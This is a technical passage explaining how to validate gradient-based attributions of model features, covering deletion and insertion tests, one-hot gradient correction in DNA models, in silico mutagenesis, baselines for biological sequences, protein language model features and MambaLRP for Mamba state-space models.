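The closest thing to a known answer for one feature on an ordinary text is the measured effect of changing the text. A deletion test removes tokens in order of their scores, highest first, and records the feature's activation after each removal. An insertion test starts with all tokens absent and adds them in the same order. If the ranking is good, the activation falls quickly during deletion and rises quickly during insertion.

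In the three-token example, gradient × input ranks the tokens 1, 3, 2, while the length of the gradient ranks them 3, 1, 2. The table gives the feature's activation at each stage, with absent tokens replaced by zero vectors and attention held fixed.

| Test and ranking | Start | After one token | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, gradient × input | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deletion, gradient length | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
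| Insertion, gradient × input | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Insertion, gradient length | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Gradient × input does better in both tests. The deletion test gives no information about token 2, because the feature is already off when token 2 is removed. In the insertion test, adding token 2 lowers the activation from 0.7 to 0.4, which shows that it suppresses the feature. Sparse features switch off easily, so it helps to run both tests or record the pre-activation.

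The results also need a comparison with random rankings, because removing almost anything can damage an input enough to change the result. In Zimmermann and Loho's tests on an image classifier, a random map beat integrated gradients (3.57 to 4.84, where lower is better) on one measure of how fast the class score falls as the regions ranked highest are removed.

### Checking one feature's input attribution

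The steps below start with the check that takes the least work. An analyst should fix the target, firing position, baseline and method before running the first step, because it is easy to adjust these choices until the map looks right. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for attribution studies for a similar reason, since scores have meaning only under the assumptions used to compute them.

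1. Add up the scores. If the method guarantees a total, as integrated gradients and RelP do, the sum should match it. A mismatch points to a bug, too few steps or a jump at the feature's threshold. A match permits one to say that the calculation is consistent, but nothing about any particular word.

2. Delete the ten highest-scoring tokens one at a time, then replace each with a plausible alternative. Do the same to ten random tokens at similar distances from the firing position. If the high-scoring tokens have much larger effects, one can say that the activation on this text depends on those words more than on typical ones. If only deletion has an effect, the feature may respond to a kind of word, or the deletion may have broken the sentence. If neither does, removing all ten together will show whether they are redundant. Large negative scores deserve the same treatment, with the expectation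 that the activation will rise.

3. Replace random groups of low-scoring tokens, as Kramár and colleagues did with low-ranked components. If the activation barely moves, one can say that the scores probably didn't miss a large cause, at least among the groups tested. If it moves a lot, the ranking is incomplete. The reliability score can help to choose which tokens to test first.

4. Recompute the map for a control, preferably several other features active at the same position, and then for the same feature with the layers below it scrambled. If the signed scores change in both cases, one can say that the map depends on this feature and on what the model learned. If they don't change for the other features, the words may still be real causes, but the map gives no reason to connect them with this feature in particular.

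5. Change the baseline, for example from an average embedding to a similar sentence without the suspected trigger. If a word keeps its high score, one can say that it matters compared with both alternatives. If its score changes, both results may be correct, and each needs its baseline stated.

The deletions and replacements in the second step take 40 forward passes, so for a text of 40 tokens or fewer it is simpler to delete each token in turn and skip the ranking. All five steps concern one activation on one text, so showing what activates the feature in general requires repeating them on other texts, including some where the feature fires weakly and some where the suspected trigger is present but the feature stays off.

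## Gradient attribution in DNA, protein and state-space models

DNA has four bases, written A, C, G and T, and proteins use 20 common amino acids, called residues once they are part of a protein chain. With so few letters, a researcher can try every possible replacement at a position and see how a unit responds, which is impractical for text. But the way many DNA models encode their input adds an error to the gradients.

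### Gradients that point away from any real sequence

Many DNA models take one-hot input, which represents A as (1, 0, 0, 0), C as (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. The four numbers at each position add up to 1. Mixtures such as (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) also add up to 1, and together these points form a simplex with the four bases at its corners.

In training, the model never sees a position whose numbers add up to anything else, so its behaviour there is arbitrary. Suppose $f$ is a unit's activation and $x_A, x_C, x_G, x_T$ are the numbers at one position. The function

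$$f + c\,(x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T - 1)$$

gives the same activation as $f$ on every real sequence, but its gradient has $c$ added to all four entries. A large $c$ would make the position look important without changing anything the unit does.

Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, remove this component by subtracting the mean of the four entries at each position:

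$$G^{\text{corrected}}_{l,a} = G_{l,a} - \frac{1}{4} \sum_b G_{l,b},$$

where $G_{l,a}$ is the gradient for base $a$ at position $l$. If the gradient is (0.9, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6), the mean is 0.6 and the corrected gradient is (0.3, −0.1, −0.2, 0). If the actual base is A, its gradient × input score falls from 0.9 to 0.3.

The correction doesn't change the estimated effect of a mutation. Replacing A with C gives an estimate of 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 before the correction and −0.1 − 0.3 = −0.4 after it. The correction matters for maps that score each base separately and for maps of gradient lengths.

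#### How well the correction works

Majdandzic and colleagues attributed their models' predictions, not hidden units. They planted short patterns, or motifs, in artificial sequences of 200 bases, and certain combinations of motifs marked a sequence as positive. They trained four small convolutional networks on these sequences, 50 times each, and compared the attribution maps with the planted motifs. The correction consistently made the maps match the motifs more closely, whether the maps came from plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad or expected gradients.

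They also measured the angle between the gradient and the simplex, which is about 73 degrees in the example above. The angle was more than 60 degrees at roughly 5 to 15 percent of positions and more than 30 degrees at 20 to 40 percent. Networks trained on real data on where proteins bind to DNA had similar angles.

Majdandzic and colleagues mostly judged the maps for real data by eye, because the correct attributions were unknown. The motifs usually looked cleaner after the correction, and the maps rarely looked worse. This is weaker evidence than the results on artificial sequences, since a clean map can still be wrong. Majdandzic and colleagues recommend always applying the correction, but warn that it often makes little visible difference and removes only one source of noise.

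A gradient along the simplex can also mislead, because it points towards mixtures of bases that don't occur in real sequences either.

A February 2026 review by Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, lists the correction among the methods that reduce noise in attribution maps. Koo co-wrote both papers, so the review is not independent confirmation. The review also says that models with accurate predictions can still have noisy gradients, which subtracting a mean won't fix.

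#### Models with learned embeddings

Some DNA and protein models look up a learned vector for each letter, as language models do for tokens. The gradient for base $a$ is then the dot product of that base's embedding $E_a$ with the gradient at the embedding, $g$. Subtracting the mean over the four bases gives

$$(E_a - \bar{E}) \cdot g,$$

where $\bar{E}$ is their average embedding. The correction therefore has the same effect on gradient × input as using the average embedding as the baseline.

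Gradient lengths are riskier to rely on in these models. If each base has an embedding of 256 coordinates, the differences between the four embeddings span at most three dimensions. The length of $g$ depends on all 256 coordinates, so a position can have a long gradient even if replacing its base would never affect the unit.

### In silico mutagenesis

In silico mutagenesis replaces each base with each of the three others, one at a time, and reruns the model. A sequence of 200 bases takes 600 forward passes, and the same passes serve every unit. Every input is a real sequence, so the model's behaviour away from the simplex doesn't affect the results, and Majdandzic and colleagues note that they need no correction.

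This makes it possible to check a gradient map completely, at least for single mutations. The gradient in the example predicts that replacing A with C, G or T will change the activation by −0.4, −0.5 or −0.3. The three reruns measure the actual changes. Testing every single-token replacement in a 100-token text, with a vocabulary of about 48,000 tokens, would take 4.8 million passes.

Substitution also works better than deletion for DNA. Cells read the coding parts of DNA in groups of three bases, so deleting one base shifts all the later groups. A feature that responds to coding sequence might switch off because of that shift, whichever base was deleted.

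Mutating one base at a time still misses redundancy, such as a second copy of a motif, just as leave-one-out does in text. Testing every pair of mutations in a 200-base sequence would take about 179,000 passes. For a sequence of 32,000 bases, even single mutations need 96,000 passes, so gradients can help to choose which positions to test.

Nagai and colleagues describe two tests of whole motifs. Removing a motif from a sequence shows whether the prediction for that sequence depends on it. Inserting the motif into many random sequences shows whether it is enough to produce the prediction alone, and averaging the results keeps the answer from depending on one background that happens to contain something relevant. Both tests would work equally well with a feature's activation as the target.

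Software such as TF-MoDISco can also group similar high-scoring stretches of DNA from many sequences into motifs. If the scores are right, this could show whether the same motif explains many of a feature's activations.

### Baselines for biological sequences

An all-zeros baseline is a poor choice for integrated gradients on one-hot DNA. The values at each position sum to 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual sequence, so every point on the path except the last is off the simplex.

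Xu, Wei and Li (2022), in *Genome-wide Nucleotide-resolution Model of Single-strand Break Site Reveals Species Evolutionary Hierarchy*, instead used (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3) at every position, based on how common A, C, G and T are in human DNA. Both ends of the path then add up to 1 at each position, and so does every point between them. If all four gradient entries share an arbitrary constant, it cancels when the scores for the four bases are added up:

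$$\sum_a (x_a - x'_a)\,c = c\,(1 - 1) = 0.$$

If the actual base is A, multiplying the gradient from the earlier example by the difference from this baseline gives 0.9 − 0.63 = 0.27. A uniform baseline gives 0.3, the same as the mean correction, and a baseline of zeros gives 0.9.

Xu and colleagues used attribution to explain a model that predicts where one strand of DNA breaks. The attributions emphasized CpGs (a C followed by a G) and the motif TGCC near the break. The team wanted a neutral baseline, an input for which the model predicts almost no chance of a break. When explaining a hidden feature, one would instead check the feature's own activation at the baseline, which could be high even if the model's prediction is near zero.

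Another option is to use a shuffled copy of the sequence as the baseline. It has real bases in the same proportions, although the points on the path between the two sequences are still mixtures of bases. A shuffle can create a motif by chance, so it helps to average the scores over several shuffles.

An ordinary shuffle also changes how often particular bases are neighbours. Human DNA has unusually few CpGs, so shuffling tends to create more of them. A feature that responds to CpGs might then be more active on the baseline than on the real sequence. A shuffle that preserves the number of each neighbouring pair avoids this. But if a feature depends only on the number of CpGs, it will be equally active on both sequences, and its scores will add up to zero.

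### A benchmark on genetic variants

The choice of baseline also seems to have affected a December 2025 benchmark, *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics* (Reynolds and Pan, 2025). Reynolds and Pan trained networks to predict height from more than half a million genetic variants in about 300,000 UK Biobank participants, then attributed the predicted height to the variants. Each input was a count of 0, 1 or 2 copies of a variant, so the simplex correction doesn't apply.

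To measure recall, they added 400 artificial variants with known relationships to height and calculated the share that each method placed in the top 1 percent. Some variants were additive, so each copy had an effect. Others were dominant, needing only one copy for their full effect, or recessive, needing two. Epistatic variants mattered only in combination with another variant.

To measure precision, they trained another network with a decoy for every real variant. They made the decoys by shuffling the genotypes among participants, so any decoy near the top of the ranking got there by chance. Precision is 1 minus the ratio of decoys to real variants in the top 1 percent.

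| Method | Recall, additive | Recall, dominant | Recall, recessive | Recall, epistatic | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Linear association test | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 | not tested |

DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP, which also compare the input with a baseline, scored almost the same as integrated gradients. Precision fell when the ranking included more variants, to 0.36 for the plain gradient and 0.24 for integrated gradients in the top 20 percent.

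The choice of baseline probably explains much of why the plain gradient did better than integrated gradients. Reynolds and Pan used a baseline with each variant set to its most common genotype. Integrated gradients multiplies by the difference between the input and this baseline, which the plain gradient does not do. Only 10 to 14 percent of participants carried each artificial dominant variant, so everyone else matched the baseline and got an integrated gradients score of exactly zero for it. SmoothGrad adds noise to every genotype, which creates a difference from the baseline even for people without the variant, and this may be why it helped integrated gradients so much.

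The benchmark ranks variants by the average size of their scores over about 33,000 people, so it gives little evidence of whether the scores for one person are right. It also tests the network and the attribution method together. If the network never learned a recessive effect, no method could find it. The results are therefore more useful for ranking variants in a population than for explaining one activation on one sequence.

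### Proteins read in both directions

ESM-2, a family of protein language models, was trained to predict hidden residues from the residues on both sides, so a feature that fires at residue 57 can depend on residue 80. The gradient calculation is the same as for text, but the attribution map has to cover the whole protein. Adding up a feature's activations over several positions doesn't favour early residues as it does in a left-to-right model, because each residue can influence every position. Testing mutations takes more compute than in a left-to-right model, because software can't reuse the results for earlier positions.

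Distant positions also matter more in proteins than they usually do in text, because a protein chain folds and residues hundreds of positions apart in the sequence can touch. A high attribution score far from the position where the feature fires may be a sign that the feature responds to such a contact.

ESM-2 does represent these contacts. *Protein contacts are already in the attention* (2026) reports that the best attention head in the 650-million-parameter version identified long-range contacts with a precision of about 0.68. When the researchers replaced the residual stream at different depths with its average, the losses suggested that contact information builds up over many layers.

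The paper's method is a faster alternative to the categorical Jacobian, which mutates each residue to every other amino acid and records how the model's predictions change at all positions. Recording a feature's activation instead would be in silico mutagenesis for that feature. Either way, a protein of 300 residues needs 5,700 forward passes, because each position has 19 alternatives.

Comparing an attribution map with known contacts is useful, but it can't validate the map. *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models for Sequence Design* (Hunklinger and Ferruz, 2025) describes studies that used gradients to attribute predictions about disordered regions and antibody binding. The researchers in those studies compared the highlighted residues with established biophysics and concluded from the good match that their models had found the right features. Hunklinger and Ferruz caution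 that the model's actual reasoning is unknown, so there is no correct answer to compare with. If a map disagrees with the biology, either the model or the attribution method could be at fault. Mutating the highlighted residues would help to tell which.

### How researchers interpret biological features now

Researchers have trained SAEs on several DNA and protein models, but mostly explain the features by comparing where they fire with databases of known biology. *InterPLM* (2024) trained SAEs with 10,240 features on a small version of ESM-2. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (2025) found that some ESM-2 features are generic and others are specific to one protein family. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that SAE activations from ESMC, a newer model, are publicly available for 6.8 billion proteins. That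 SAE keeps the 64 largest of 16,384 features at each residue, so gradients miss the TopK competition between its features.

Guan, He and Zhang (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to study HyenaDNA, a small model of human DNA. They compared features from its third layer with known binding sites on chromosome 14. One feature fired consistently on the base C, and others matched the binding motifs of particular proteins. Precision was relatively high, but recall varied, so a feature that fired mostly at the right kind of site could still miss many such sites. For the much larger DNA model Evo 2, *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) cites earlier work that linked SAE features to coding sequences and to promoters, where cells start copying a gene.

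Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, went beyond database labels and tested whether the shape of the protein backbone around a residue, mostly within ten residues on either side, could predict whether a feature in ESM-2 fires there. At layer 4, the prediction was significantly better than chance for 92.8 percent of features. Significance is easy to reach here because a typical feature fires on about 1 percent of residues. Only 18 percent of the features with a significant match scored above 0.3, on a scale where chance was about 0.01 and a perfect prediction would be 1.

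The geometry could still separate features with the same database label. Four features were all labeled "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain" but fired on different parts of that domain.

Setlur and colleagues also reduced features' activations and measured the change in ESM-2's predicted contacts. For many of the 200 features tested, this changed the predictions more than altering matched control features did. The test measures the features' effect on the predictions and doesn't show which residues activated them.

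None of these feature studies reports using gradients to trace an activation back to input positions. Nagai and colleagues call the evidence for most feature labels indirect and suggest perturbing the sequence as a more direct test.

#### Tracing features in a folding model

*Structure, Not Sequence* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, using gradients to connect features in ESMFold. ESMFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure by passing ESM-2's output through 48 further blocks, called the trunk. The trunk keeps one vector for each residue and another for each pair of residues, so some features fire on pairs. Liu and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on both kinds of vector at five depths. They used integrated gradients to score how much each earlier feature contributed to a later one, with all the earlier features set to zero as the baseline.

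They tested these connections by removing the earlier feature and measuring the change in the later one. The change was 1.42 times as large as for a control matched in size and direction, which supports the connections on average, though the margin is modest. They also judged each connection against known biochemistry, which supported 79 percent of connections between features of the same kind, 75 percent of those from residue features to pair features, and 63 percent of those from pair features to residue features. One rejected connection ran from a feature for glycine and histidine to one for pairs of bonded cysteines. Such a connection could be an attribution error, a bad label or something odd that the model really does.

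The scores stop at earlier features and don't continue to the amino acids. Liu and colleagues use a feature's activation at each residue to show where it acts on a protein. They justify this with a gradient, which is the feature's encoder row wherever the feature fires and zero elsewhere. This is correct, but only because the gradient stops at the SAE's input vector, which already contains information from other residues. Finding the amino acids responsible would require continuing the backward pass through the earlier blocks and ESM-2.

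*Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* (2026) also connects features across layers, by replacing parts of ESM-2 with transcoders. Its circuits account for the model's performance on tasks such as classifying protein families.

### Influence that passes through a state

Recurrent and state-space models keep a fixed-size summary of the input so far, called a state, and update it at each step instead of using attention over earlier positions. They suit long DNA sequences because their computation grows in proportion to the sequence length, whereas with attention it grows with the square of the length.

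In a simple linear version, the state $h_t$ depends on the previous state and the current input $x_t$:

$$h_t = A\,h_{t-1} + B\,x_t, \qquad y_t = C\,h_t.$$

The gradient of the output $y_t$ with respect to an earlier input $x_s$ is $C A^{t-s} B$. An input from 50 steps ago has about 0.5 percent of the influence of the current one if $A$ is 0.9, and about 61 percent if $A$ is 0.99. The small gradient at 0.9 is correct, because little of the input remains in the state.

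In older recurrent networks, the state also passes through a squashing function at each step, which can make a small gradient misleading. A strongly activated state may keep information for a long time while on the flat part of that function, where the gradient is small.

#### Gates that depend on the input

Mamba, a state-space architecture from 2023, lets $A$, $B$ and $C$ change with the input, so the model can decide at each step what to keep. Writing out all the updates gives

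$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} C_t \,\big(A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{s+1}\big)\, B_s\, x_s.$$

The factor in front of each $x_s$ acts as an attention weight from position $t$ to position $s$, although these factors don't have to add up to one. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) credits Ali and others with this view of Mamba as a hidden form of attention, which allows attention-based explanations. *MambaLRP* objects that attention-based scores can fail to match what a token contributes. The scores also can't be negative.

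Gradient × input has a different problem, because an input now affects both the content of the state and how much of the state survives. Suppose a state after two inputs is

$$h_2 = (0.5\,x_2)\,x_1 + x_2,$$

with $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$. The state is 2.5. The second input adds 1 directly and also controls how much of the first input remains.

| Method | First input | Second input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
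| Gradient × input | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Gradient × input, gate frozen at 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Effect of setting the input to zero | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

The ordinary gradient scores add up to more than the state, but in this example they match the effects of removing each input. Freezing the gate makes the scores add up to the state, but gives the second input no credit for preserving the first. Freezing attention in a transformer causes the same omission. With realistic, nonlinear gates, the ordinary scores can also differ from the removal effects.

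#### MambaLRP

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues designed MambaLRP so that its scores add up to the model's output. The method treats $A$, $B$ and $C$ as constants in the backward pass, freezes the SiLU activations, and applies the half rule where Mamba multiplies its output by a gate. The scores sum to nearly the whole output, and biases account for most of the remainder. Gradient × input scores miss the total by a wide margin.

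They then ran two deletion tests, removing the most relevant tokens first in one and last in the other. With a good ranking, the output falls quickly in the first test and slowly in the second. The table gives the difference between the two results, with the score for the predicted class as the attribution target. Higher is better, and a random ranking scores about zero.

| Method | Film reviews, Mamba-2.8B | Medical biographies, Mamba-2.8B | Images, Vim-S |
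|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | −0.043 | −1.434 | −0.018 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.675 | −1.908 | 0.209 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.322 | 1.937 | 1.217 |
| Hidden attention with gradients | 0.341 | 5.326 | 2.676 |
| LRP with only normalization frozen | 0.820 | 5.305 | 2.548 |
| MambaLRP | 1.157 | 7.083 | 4.715 |

Gradient × input was no better than random on two of these tests and much worse on the medical biographies, which suggests it is a poor default for Mamba. Freezing the state-space parameters affected MambaLRP's score far more than either of the method's other two rules did. Without it, the score fell from 1.978 to 0.577 for film reviews on a smaller model, and from 4.715 to 0.144 for images.

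MambaLRP can also identify relevant tokens far back in the input. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues hid a passkey among repeated filler sentences and asked Mamba-2.8B to retrieve it. The highest-scoring tokens were at the passkey's position, even in long contexts. In another test, with documents of up to 8,192 tokens, most of the relevant tokens were among the last few, but some came from much earlier. For example, when the model gave the year of an album's release, the relevant tokens included dates earlier in the text.

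All these tests evaluate attributions for a model's output, not for the activation of a hidden feature. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues say their rules should also work for other architectures with multiplicative gates. HyenaDNA has such gates, so the rules might help trace its SAE features back to individual bases. Mutating low-scoring bases as well as high-scoring ones would help catch bases that affect a feature only through the gates.
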